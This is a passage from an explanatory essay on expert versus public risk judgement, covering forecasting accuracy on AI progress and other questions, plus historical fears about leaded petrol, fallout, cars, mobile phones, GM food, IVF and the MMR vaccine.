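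Weather forecasting meets both conditions. An American forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and makes similar forecasts hundreds of times a year in all kinds of weather. So weather forecasters are very well calibrated, meaning that when they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

Underwriters get much less feedback on their accuracy. Senior underwriters train junior ones by checking whether their judgements agree, so a shared error can pass from one generation to the next. If an underwriter wrongly accepts an applicant, the mistake may not be discovered until the customer dies 20 years into a 25-year policy. Wright and colleagues add that experts in parts of the nuclear industry who estimate the chance of a major accident may never get any feedback.

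Even plentiful feedback doesn't help people who ignore it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but one study found that they judged the frequency of different hands no better than lay people, probably because they had no reason to keep track. Feedback can also mislead when people act on their own predictions. A waiter who expects a poor tip and gives poor service will probably get a poor tip, and will think the prediction was good. Conversely, if a public warning leads people to prevent a harm, the expert who gave it may look wrong.

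Helicopter pilots show that experts can learn about rare accidents if someone investigates each one and circulates the findings. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) compared 36 experienced Turkish army pilots with 28 trainees of the same sex and educational background. After every accident, a committee sent all units a report on the causes, which the pilots discussed. Trainees heard only what their instructors chose to tell them. Both groups rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident, including power loss and bird strikes. The average correlation between these ratings and the incidents' actual frequencies was 0.29 for the pilots and –0.04 for the trainees.

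A correlation of 0.29 is still low. The pilots seem to have considered severity as well as frequency, because they gave higher ratings to incidents they thought more likely to injure or kill someone, even after Thomson and colleagues allowed for how often each incident happened. The same ambiguity affected the 1985 study, and here it made the experts look less accurate. The trainees were learning to fly, so the study doesn't show how pilots compare with the general public.

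New technologies usually give experts little feedback on their risk estimates. Few accidents have happened yet, slow harms have not had time to appear, and the technology may change before anyone learns much from its early failures. Experts usually know far more than lay people about how a new technology works, but they may still misjudge how often it will go wrong or how many people it will hurt.

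Experts had little to learn from when they assessed "mad cow disease", a new hazard. In the early 1990s, British experts had to judge how likely people were to become infected by eating beef from herds with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. They had no earlier human outbreak to use as a guide, and because the illness takes years to appear, they could not quickly find out whether they were wrong. People later died, and Wright and colleagues describe the number of deaths as poorly predicted. Politicians had picked out expert predictions that would reassure a frightened public. The reassurance sounded as authoritative as a weather forecast, but the experts had no comparable record of successful predictions.

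### Scoring forecasts

Forecasting tournaments avoid the argument about what "risk" means, because each question has a date and a rule for deciding the answer. They also let researchers compare ordinary people with subject experts and "superforecasters", people who have made unusually accurate forecasts in the past.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to the gap between the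 50th and 3rd percentiles.

This is stronger evidence for expertise than anything in the older studies, but the experts' performance was modest. Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favored both rules. Lay people who expected dramatic events would have scored badly on such questions, but might score better in a period when dramatic events were common.

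AI progressed faster than both experts and superforecasters expected. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four questions about AI progress, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Knowledge of the field evidently made the experts more accurate, but their forecasts were still not good.

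The public also did worse on a test with more everyday questions. *ForecastBench* draws questions from sources such as prediction markets and economic data, and scores each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a score of 0.145 for the median public forecast and 0.111 for the median superforecast. The public median was based on an average of 49 people per question, compared with only eight for the superforecasters, so the larger crowd did not make up for the difference in skill. Leech (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters*, likewise found strong evidence that top forecasters beat the public, but surprisingly little evidence that they beat experts.

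Progress on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, is unusually easy to learn to forecast because new scores appear every few months. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of these scores from 2021 to 2023, and most forecasters at first expected far too little progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters were still guessing too low. Forecasts for 2025 were closer still. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results. The median forecast was that AI would solve 40% of the problems on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, and the best score was 40.7%. On a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

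### The same AI questions for everyone

The most direct comparison on AI is a regular survey in which experts, superforecasters and the public answer the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes its design. Few of the forecasts can be checked yet, and the early results show little difference in accuracy between the groups.

In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with a large reward for each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts' median estimate was 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030, and that the other two groups gave similar figures. Some respondents gave low estimates because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which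 they thought ruled out the earlier dates regardless of what AI could do. Because the groups' estimates were so close, they can reveal little about which group forecasts best.

A second question was about the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The record in April 2026 was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months of the year left, this result was already above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two.

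The groups disagreed more about when AI would be able to do eight-hour tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Forecasters of every kind have mostly erred by expecting too little from AI, so the public's date is probably the least accurate.

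All these questions are about what AI will be able to do, and someone can be wrong about that but right about whether it will hurt people. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the two kinds of judgement were linked in its 2022 tournament. Participants who did well on the 38 short-term questions were about as worried about human extinction and other long-term catastrophes as those who did badly, with every correlation close to zero. The public's poor forecasting scores are therefore a reason to distrust its predictions of when AI will advance, but they are little evidence of whether it fears AI too much or too little.

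## Which public fears were borne out?

Leaded petrol, fallout from nuclear bomb tests and the motor car all frightened the public, and all did serious damage. This section covers only fears that came true, so it can't show how often fears do (Mazur's attempt at a count comes later). The cases do show when people became afraid, whom they believed, and how closely their fear matched the harm.

### Leaded petrol

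In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped petrol engines from "knocking", a fault that limited their power. A penny's worth treated a gallon. Lead was already a notorious poison, and its effects on the nerves had been known since Roman times (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*). Specialists objected before the new petrol went on sale. In a letter of October 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985, *A 'Gift of God'?*). Clark expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) lists private warnings from scientists at Harvard, Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

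The Public Health Service considered running its own tests, but the director of the relevant division objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on the industry's data. The industry had none. Thomas Midgley, who had led the research, told the Surgeon General that the company had given the question "very serious consideration" but had done no experiments. He still predicted that the average street would have too little lead for anyone to detect. Sales began in February 1923, and drivers bought about 300 million gallons in a little over two years.

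Public alarm began in late October 1924, when men making the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey started to hallucinate and turn violent. Five died within days. According to Rosner and Markowitz, more than 80% of the 49 workers in that part of the plant died or suffered severe poisoning. A supervisor suggested that the men had gone insane from overwork. Reporters then learned of earlier deaths at plants in Ohio and southern New Jersey. *The Ethyl conflict & the media* (Kovarik, 1994) puts the total number of deaths at 17 or more.

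After the fifth death at Bayway, New York City's board of health banned leaded petrol and made using it in the city a misdemeanour, according to a newspaper report reprinted in *Gasoline Additive Kills Standard Oil Scientists, Nov. 5, 1924* (2024). Philadelphia, New Jersey and other places also banned sales. New York kept its ban for more than three years.

The extent of public fear is harder to gauge. There were no opinion polls in 1924, and the stories of national hysteria come largely from company memoirs and the histories that relied on them. Kovarik checked those stories against 124 articles in seven New York newspapers and found no evidence of panic. Workers coined the nickname "loony gas", which the companies blamed on the press, and it appeared in only 12 of the headlines. The bans and the long run of coverage show widespread concern, but they don't show how many drivers shared it.

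### A quick poison or a slow one?

Concentrated tetraethyl lead could drive a refinery worker mad. Petrol contained only about one part in a thousand, so the danger to people in the street came from breathing lead dust from exhausts every day for years.

At first even the best-known critic confused the two. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told newspapers that a car with engine trouble on Fifth Avenue could cause "gas poisoning and mania" among passers-by. General Motors had told him in 1922 that cars would carry the undiluted compound in a second tank. He corrected himself within days and said the real threat was slow poisoning from lead powder. He estimated that as much as a ton a day would be left on Fifth Avenue if every car used the fuel. By the following May his estimate was 300 pounds a day. Midgley did not dispute that figure, but said the dust would wash away.

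Newspaper readers could therefore have feared either quick or slow poisoning. The timing suggests that quick poisoning alarmed them. Leaded petrol had been on sale for 20 months, and exhaust was no dirtier in November 1924 than in September, but cities acted only after men had died delirious. Yet the health boards also banned the diluted fuel, and the dispute over slow poisoning continued long after the Bayway plant had closed.

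Henderson made that argument in full at a conference called by the Surgeon General in May 1925. He said that lead accumulates in the body, so a house painter or printer might already carry as much as he could tolerate, and a little more from the street could make him ill. He also cited the industry's and government's own experiments, in which the dust in a chamber used for exhaust tests was 10% lead, and control animals that should have had no exposure had absorbed lead from the laboratory. A month earlier, in a speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he had predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public or the government noticed.

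The day after the fifth Bayway death, the US Bureau of Mines released a study and reported that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". General Motors had paid for the study, and the Ethyl Corporation, set up to sell the additive, had a contractual right to approve the results before publication. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, objected that the researchers had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let dust collect. Emery Hayhurst, a consultant to Ethyl, wrote an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* citing reports of "complete safety".

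Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925 while a committee of seven experts investigated. The committee had seven months and examined 252 men, comparing drivers and garage workers who had used leaded petrol with others who had not, and with men from two dusty lead plants. In January 1926 Howell, Chesley and colleagues reported in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* that there were "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use.

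The same report contains one of the most accurate forecasts in the dispute. The committee wrote that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead could cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It urged the government to keep studying the question as use spread. Sales resumed, but Ethyl and scientists it paid did the later research instead.

Public concern faded, and people forgot it had existed. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed health-based limits on lead in petrol in 1972, the official in charge struggled to find scientists who would publicly support the limits, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. In 1984 *The New York Times* described a ban in Chicago as the first of its kind, although the newspaper had covered New York's ban sixty years earlier.

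By then the harm was widespread. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had, as young children, blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre, the threshold for clinical concern at the time of the study. The estimate is based on national blood surveys from 1976 onwards and on sales of leaded petrol for earlier years. Using earlier findings on lead and intelligence, the paper also estimates an average loss of 2.6 IQ points per person, or 824 million points in all, with an average loss of 5.9 points among people born between 1966 and 1970. These figures include lead from paint and pipes, but petrol was the main source from the 1940s to the late 1980s.

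Estimates of deaths are much less certain. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) credits the worldwide ban with preventing more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. But *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure* attributes 1.48 million deaths in 2021 to lead from all sources, with an uncertainty range from below zero to about 3.1 million.

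Exhaust from leaded petrol did slowly poison the public, as people had feared, but the fear that it would drive passers-by mad was overblown. Even Henderson did not quite foresee the harm, because he expected a great many recognisable cases of lead poisoning. Much of the harm was instead a loss of a few IQ points per child, too few for a parent or doctor to notice.

### Fallout from bomb tests

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Radioactive dust, or fallout, settled on inhabited islands nearby and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The crew fell ill, and one man died that September.

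Public worry grew over the next few years. In a 1957 Gallup poll, about half of Americans said that fallout was a real danger, and the historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes "a full-blown fallout scare" in the years before the 1963 test ban. Fear of nuclear war certainly contributed, but people also worried specifically that fallout from the tests would land on pasture and reach children through cows' milk. Much of the concern was about strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium and stores in bone, where it could cause bone cancer or leukaemia. Scientists supplied most of these details, and some campaigned against testing.

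In February 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear tests, named strontium-90 and iodine-131 as the most hazardous substances in fallout, but assured the public that testing posed little danger. Time's *The Atom*, published after a later round of Soviet tests, quotes the physicist Edward Teller calling the danger "grossly and improperly exaggerated". The Public Health Service said the additional risk was slight and very few people would be affected. Time reported that most American children had about ten units of strontium-90 in their bodies, well below the official tolerance of 50.

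That comparison was reassuring only if doses below the tolerance level did no harm. If every dose adds even a tiny risk, exposing a whole population will cause many cancers. A scientist who thought the risk to any one child was negligible and a parent who thought the tests would kill children could both have been right.

Members of the public also helped to collect evidence. From 1958 a citizens' group and university scientists in St. Louis asked parents to send in their children's milk teeth, which retain strontium absorbed while they form. Families sent roughly 300,000. The amount of strontium-90 in the teeth rose as nuclear testing increased and fell after testing was cut back. The teeth proved that fallout was getting into children's bodies, which nobody seriously disputed by then, but they could not show how many children would become ill.

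In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France and China did not sign, and the last atmospheric test took place in China in 1980, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*.

Later estimates support the public's main worry. In 1997 scientists at the US National Cancer Institute calculated that iodine-131 from the Nevada tests would cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers among Americans, with a plausible range of 11,300 to 212,000. The same population would be expected to develop about 400,000 without the fallout. Thyroid cancer is usually treatable, so deaths would be far fewer. A later federal study estimated that fallout from tests around the world might eventually cause about 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Doctors cannot tell a cancer caused by fallout from any other, so researchers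 get these figures by multiplying estimated doses by the cancer risk seen in people exposed to more radiation.

The fear of cancer was therefore borne out, as was the fear that milk would be a major route of exposure. However, the best-documented harm came from iodine in the thyroid, not from the strontium in bones that people had worried about. The treaty prevented some harm, though nobody can say how much testing would have continued without it.

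### The motor car

The deaths caused by cars were obvious without scientific study. More Americans died in car accidents in the four years after the First World War than had died in battle in France, according to a passage by the historian Peter Norton in Streetsblog USA's *How Cars Won the Early Battle for the Streets* (2011). Newspapers publicised the comparison widely. Many of the victims were pedestrians, and the deaths of children caused particular anger.

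Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* documents this anger. Letters to the *St. Louis Star* called for an "antiautomobile league". Crowds attacked reckless drivers, and cartoonists drew the grim reaper at the wheel. Juries tended to make the motorist pay regardless of who was at fault. According to a University of Virginia article on Norton's work, the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* wrote in 1923 that when a driver hit a child darting into the road, the plea of unavoidable accident was "the perjury of a murderer".

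Officials mostly shared the public's view. The street was open to everyone by custom and law, and judges held that drivers had to avoid pedestrians. A New York traffic judge said in 1923 that "nobody has any inherent right to run an automobile at all".

That year Cincinnati voted on whether to require every car to have a device limiting its speed to 25 miles an hour. Some 42,000 people had signed the petition, according to an account of Norton's book *Fighting Traffic*. *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*, in Cincinnati Magazine, reports that only 14,012 people voted for the measure and 92,427 voted against it. Opponents had campaigned hard, saying that the rule would isolate the city and make it a laughing stock, and that the device would be useless on a car coasting downhill. Some voters may have feared cars but thought this was a bad remedy. Even so, the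 result suggests that petition signatures are a poor guide to what people will give up.

The motor industry also tried to change whom people blamed for traffic casualties. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned that bad publicity about casualties could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions", and wanted to persuade city people that streets were for vehicles. "Jaywalker" had once meant a country visitor who got in other pedestrians' way. Norton's *Fighting Traffic* explains that by 1930 it meant someone who crossed a street improperly. Norton argues that motoring groups had by then redefined the city street through laws, social norms and engineering standards.

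Road deaths kept rising as public anger faded. Cincinnati recorded 103 in the year of the vote, 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934. Across the United States, annual deaths rose from about 18,000 in 1923 to a peak of nearly 55,000 in 1972, and have been around 40,000 in recent years. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.19 million people die on the world's roads each year.

People had some reason to worry less about cars. The American death rate per mile driven is about a twentieth of what it was in the early 1920s, and fewer than one in five of those killed are pedestrians. But part of that improvement came from people staying out of the street, especially children, who no longer play there. Most people also became drivers, and people who enjoy a technology tend to rate it as safer. The spread of car ownership therefore probably reduced the fear too, even though it put more people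 at risk.

The 1920s fear of cars was borne out, and the eventual death toll was far larger than the one that had caused the outrage. But expecting cars to go on killing people took little foresight, since the letter-writers were responding to deaths they had seen or read about.

### When the fear came, and what people knew

In all three cases the public became afraid after the first people were harmed but before most of the harm occurred, so the fears were unimpressive as predictions but could still have been useful as warnings. New York banned leaded petrol in 1924, more than forty years before the birth of the Americans who would lose the most IQ points to lead.

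Five deaths at one refinery were enough to set off the lead scare, and one sick crew was enough to set off the fallout scare. This is consistent with later research on signal value. Public fear of cars did not depend on such a signal, because deaths were frequent and happened in the street.

Lay people could judge cars for themselves, but they could not see lead accumulating in the blood or iodine in the thyroid, so they depended on specialists, who disagreed with one another. Clark and Henderson understood the danger of leaded exhaust before the public did, so public fear of it was not independent evidence. Lay people could, however, assess whether the experts who reassured them had something to gain. General Motors had paid for the study that cleared its own product, and the Atomic Energy Commission was vouching for the safety of its own tests. Hamilton told the Surgeon General in 1925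 that workers would always doubt a favourable result that the company had funded. They were right to doubt that one, but distrust is a crude test that has also led people to reject sound assurances about vaccines.

How long the fears lasted was also not in proportion to the danger. Worry about fallout persisted until the main testing powers stopped atmospheric tests. By 1950 the public was calm about leaded petrol and cars, though both were still dangerous. Worry about leaded petrol had died down after the 1926 report, when most of the lead had yet to be burned, and anger at cars had subsided while the number of deaths was still climbing.

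## Which public fears came to little?

Mobile phones, genetically modified food, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) all frightened large numbers of people. None of them has done the harm people feared on anything like the scale they feared.

| | Mobile phones | Modified food | IVF | MMR vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | A widower suing over his wife's death | Campaigners and a few scientists | Scientists, doctors and theologians | A doctor, in a medical journal |
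| When the fear spread | 1993 | Late 1990s | Before the first birth in 1978 | From 1998 |
| Signs that it was widespread | Calls to phone companies, later polls | Polls, supermarket withdrawals | A 1969 poll | Falling vaccination |
| Harm feared | Brain cancer | Illness from eating it | Damaged children, social breakdown | Autism |
| What happened | No detectable rise in brain cancer | No detectable illness | Mostly healthy children, slightly more birth defects | No more autism, but more measles |

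### Mobile phones and brain cancer

In early 1993, David Reynard of Florida said on the television programme *Larry King Live* that a mobile phone had caused the brain tumour that killed his wife. Thousands of worried users rang their phone companies, The Independent reported, and investors sold shares in the industry. According to Time's *Dialing P for Panic*, sales that had been growing by 20% to 70% a year temporarily stalled.

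One death was almost no evidence that mobile phones cause brain tumours, because some users of any popular product will develop them by chance. Reason's *Fear of Phoning*, a sceptical commentary, added that Reynard's wife had shown symptoms within months of first using the phone, whereas such tumours take years to develop. But the industry had little evidence that phones were safe, either. Motorola claimed that "thousands of studies" had proved its phones safe, but when asked to name three, a spokesman could cite only a ten-year-old report and two others with ambiguous results. As far as anyone can now tell, Motorola was right, although General Motors had given equally thin assurances about leaded petrol and was wrong.

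Mild concern about mobile phones lasted for years. In Eurobarometer's *Electromagnetic Fields* (2010), 67% of the 26,602 people interviewed across the European Union thought that handsets affected their health at least to some extent. Only 46% said they were concerned about the health risks of electromagnetic fields, and handsets came near the bottom of a list of 15 environmental hazards. The world already had about five billion mobile subscriptions, so the worry evidently did not stop many people from buying a phone.

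In May 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the radio waves that phones emit as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". The label refers to the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk. Some studies had found more gliomas, a type of brain cancer, among phone users, but IARC's 31 scientists could not rule out chance or bias. In one study the heaviest users, who averaged half an hour a day over ten years, had a 40% higher risk of glioma.

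Studies of this kind usually ask people with a tumour, and a comparison group without one, how much they used a phone years earlier. Skeptic explains that patients searching for a cause may overestimate their use, and that those who suspect their phone caused the tumour may be more willing to take part. Some studies found more tumours on the side of the head where patients said they held the phone and fewer on the other side, with no increase overall. A phone is unlikely to protect the other side of the brain, so patients had probably misremembered which side they used.

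Two years later, a European review, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), still listed phones among the cases where "the jury is still out". Few studies covered more than ten years of use, no studies of children had been completed, and most research concerned old analogue phones.

Researchers have since followed people who used phones for much longer. A 2024 study of more than 250,000 people found no increased risk of brain cancer (Pappas, *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields*). Researchers in 14 countries also found no increased risk for children when they compared 899 young patients with 1,910 others (Elwood and Karipidis, 2026, *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme*).

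The WHO commissioned a review of all this work, *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024), which combined results from 63 articles covering 22 countries. For glioma, the relative risk was 1.01, where 1 means that phone users and non-users fell ill equally often. The 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) was 0.89 to 1.13. The risk did not rise with years of use, hours of calls or number of calls. Among people who had used phones for at least ten years, the studies least prone to bias gave a relative risk of 0.95. The reviewers rated this evidence as "moderate certainty", the highest rating observational studies could get for a finding of this kind.

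Animal experiments are less reassuring. Another of the WHO's 13 reviews found, with high certainty, more gliomas and heart tumours in male rats exposed to radio waves. Elwood and Karipidis, who both worked on the human cancer review, report heavy criticism of the rat review for picking out isolated positive results and relying on two flawed studies. Critics of their side object that the WHO's reviewers overlap with the commission that writes the exposure guidelines, of which Karipidis is a member.

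*Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies* (2026) argues that a study of 776,156 British women, which found no increase in brain tumours, would have missed a real effect if phones made tumours grow faster. This is a fair point about the limits of one study, but the paper assumes the effect rather than observing it.

An advisory group has recommended that IARC look at the evidence again before 2030, according to EMF-Portal. In September 2026 the US health department asked people who believed that phones or Wi-Fi had harmed them to send in their stories, which is the same kind of evidence that Reynard offered in 1993.

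### How small a risk can a study exclude?

In 1993 there was no good evidence that phones caused cancer, but only because nobody had thoroughly studied long-term use. Evidence of no harm is harder to get, because it requires studies large and accurate enough that they would probably have found the harm if it existed.

Karipidis and colleagues found a relative risk of 1.06 for brain tumours in children and young adults who used mobile phones, close to the 1.01 for glioma in adults. But the confidence interval for the younger group ran from 0.74 to 1.51, so those studies alone can't rule out a 50% increase in risk.

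The width of the interval depends mainly on how many people fall ill, not on how many the researchers follow. If a study finds *a* cases among users and *b* cases among an equal number of non-users, the standard error of the logarithm of the relative risk is about √(1/*a* + 1/*b*), and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If phones have no effect and both groups have the same number of cases, the study needs about 850 cases in each group to exclude a 10% increase. Excluding a 1% increase takes about 78,000 in each group, or about 155,000 in all, roughly the number of gliomas diagnosed worldwide in 2008. A larger study also doesn't correct errors in patients' memories.

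Cancer registries, which record nearly every case in a country, help with both problems. *Trends in the incidence of brain cancer* (2025), a Spanish registry study, argues that because most people now use a mobile phone, even a fairly small added risk should show up as extra cases. In New Zealand, the rate of glioma among people aged 10 to 69 fell slightly between 1995 and 2020. Elwood and Karipidis say this rules out a 15% increase among all users, even if tumours take 20 years to appear. It would also rule out a 2.5-fold risk confined to the tenth of the population who use phones most, which would add the same 15% to the total. A high risk in a smaller group could still go unnoticed.

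No study can rule out harm entirely. IARC's rules state that the possibility of a very small risk "can never be excluded", and by 2013 it had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer. Hansen and Tickner therefore require "high confidence" that a harm is absent, which they define as a probability of at least 67%, before an alarm is called false.

Researchers can show that a risk is too small to justify the original fear. A 13% increase in glioma, the top of the 2024 interval, would mean about one extra case a year for every 330,000 people at the worldwide rate of 2008. The fear of 1993 was overblown even if an effect of that size exists.

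### Genetically modified food

Researchers have no comparable studies of people who eat genetically modified food. Americans have eaten it since the mid-1990s, mostly as ingredients made from maize and soya, but few could say how much they have eaten, and labelling became compulsory nationally only in 2022.

The gap between public and scientific opinion on genetically modified food was unusually wide. In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2015, 88% of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science said such food was generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. In 2020 Pew reported on 20 countries and territories, where a median of 48% called it unsafe and 13% called it safe. Many of the rest said they did not know enough to judge. In Britain in 1999, the fear was strong enough that supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand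 products.

People had a plausible reason to worry about allergies from genetically modified food. In the 1990s an American seed company put a gene from the Brazil nut into soya beans to make better animal feed. Tests published in 1996 showed that the modified beans contained a major nut allergen, and the company abandoned them. Testing may therefore have prevented some of the harm people feared, though one abandoned product does not show that the danger was common.

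The US National Academies published the most thorough review, *Genetically Engineered Crops*, in 2016. The committee examined animal feeding experiments and the chemical make-up of the crops, and found no evidence that the modified foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It also compared disease rates in the United States and Canada with those in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten very little modified food. Cancer, obesity, diabetes, coeliac disease, food allergies and autism had not risen in North America in a pattern that matched the consumption of modified food. This comparison would probably have shown a large effect, but it could have missed a small one because diets and diagnoses differ between populations in many other ways.

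The best-known experiment suggesting that genetically modified crops are harmful shows how small studies produce false alarms. In 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini published photographs of rats with huge tumours after two years on genetically modified maize. Each group had only ten rats of each sex, from a strain that often develops tumours anyway, so a few extra cases in one group meant little. The journal retracted the paper in 2013. An EU-funded team later repeated the two-year test of the same maize with groups of 50 of each sex, and in 2019 reported no adverse effects.

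The fear of eating genetically modified food was overblown, although the evidence is less direct than it is for phones. Fears about farming had more basis, because many modified crops tolerate a weedkiller, and farmers who sprayed it year after year ended up with weeds that survive it. The National Academies called this a major agricultural problem, but it does not make the food dangerous.

Refusing genetically modified food also caused problems. During a severe food shortage in 2002, Zambia's government refused American maize because some of it was modified. Aid agencies had to find other grain, and nobody has established how many people went hungry for longer as a result.

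### Test-tube babies

Scientists raised much of the alarm about IVF before the first IVF baby was born. In 1971 the Medical Research Council refused to fund the British pioneers Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, partly because it wanted to see results from other primates first. The American ethicist Leon Kass argued that doctors had no right to expose a future child to unknown risks of deformity. James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, told a congressional committee in 1974 that "all hell will break loose, politically and morally".

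Lay people were uneasy too. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans said that techniques such as IVF were against God's will. Louise Brown was born in Oldham in July 1978, apparently healthy, and in a Gallup poll the next month 60% of Americans favoured IVF. Her birth seems to have reassured people quickly, although one healthy baby is weak evidence that the technique is safe.

More than ten million children have now been born through IVF and related techniques, and the great majority are healthy. Birth defects are slightly more common among these children than among others. A 2013 analysis by Michèle Hansen and colleagues combined 45 studies and found that they were 1.32 times as likely to have a birth defect. A 2024 Nordic study of 7.7 million births found major heart defects in 1.84% of children conceived with these techniques and 1.15% of others, a difference of about seven cases per thousand.

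Some of that excess probably comes from the parents, who are older on average and have fertility problems. In a 2012 Australian study, allowing for differences between parents reduced the added risk after standard IVF to 7%, which could easily have been due to chance. After a variant in which doctors inject a single sperm into the egg, the added risk was still 57%.

The more serious harm came from transferring several embryos at once, which IVF clinics often did to improve the chance of pregnancy. This produced many twins and triplets, who are much more likely than single babies to be born too early, to die or to have cerebral palsy. Clinics have since moved towards transferring one embryo at a time.

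Kass was right that the first patients were taking an unknown risk on a child's behalf, and there did turn out to be some risk. But the expected wave of badly damaged children never came, so that fear was overblown. The prediction of social breakdown is too vague to judge as a whole. Evidence has gone against one specific part of it, the claim that children conceived in a laboratory would have troubled relationships with their parents. The psychologist Susan Golombok followed such families for years and found the children about as well adjusted as others.

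### The MMR vaccine and autism

In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents of eight linked the start of symptoms to the MMR vaccine. At a press conference Wakefield recommended separate vaccines instead of the combined one.

The paper had no comparison group, so it could not show whether autism was more common among vaccinated children. About nine in ten British children received MMR early in their second year, shortly before the age at which parents often notice the signs of autism. Thousands of parents would therefore have seen those signs soon after the injection even if the vaccine did not cause them. The journalist Brian Deer later found that lawyers preparing a case against the manufacturers had paid Wakefield, and that the paper misreported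 the children's histories. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, and Wakefield lost his licence to practise.

A 2019 study by Anders Hviid and colleagues used Denmark's national health records to follow 657,461 children born between 1999 and 2010, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. Children who received the MMR vaccine had a relative risk of autism of 0.93 compared with unvaccinated children (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). This excludes an increase of more than about 2%, making the study far more informative than any available on genetically modified food. The researchers also looked for a vulnerable minority that the average might hide, but found no increase among children with an autistic brother or sister. Nor did they find a cluster of diagnoses in the period after vaccination.

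This has not ended the dispute. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to call the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility for infant vaccines. For MMR, the Danish study rules out all but a tiny effect, and no study of any product could rule out every effect, however small.

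### Measles

The fear that the MMR vaccine caused autism was overblown, but it did a good deal of harm, because parents who refused the vaccine left their children unprotected against measles. In England the share of two-year-olds with the MMR vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04. Measles spreads so easily that roughly 95% of people need to be immune to stop it. England and Wales had 56 confirmed measles cases in 1998 and 1,370 in 2008.

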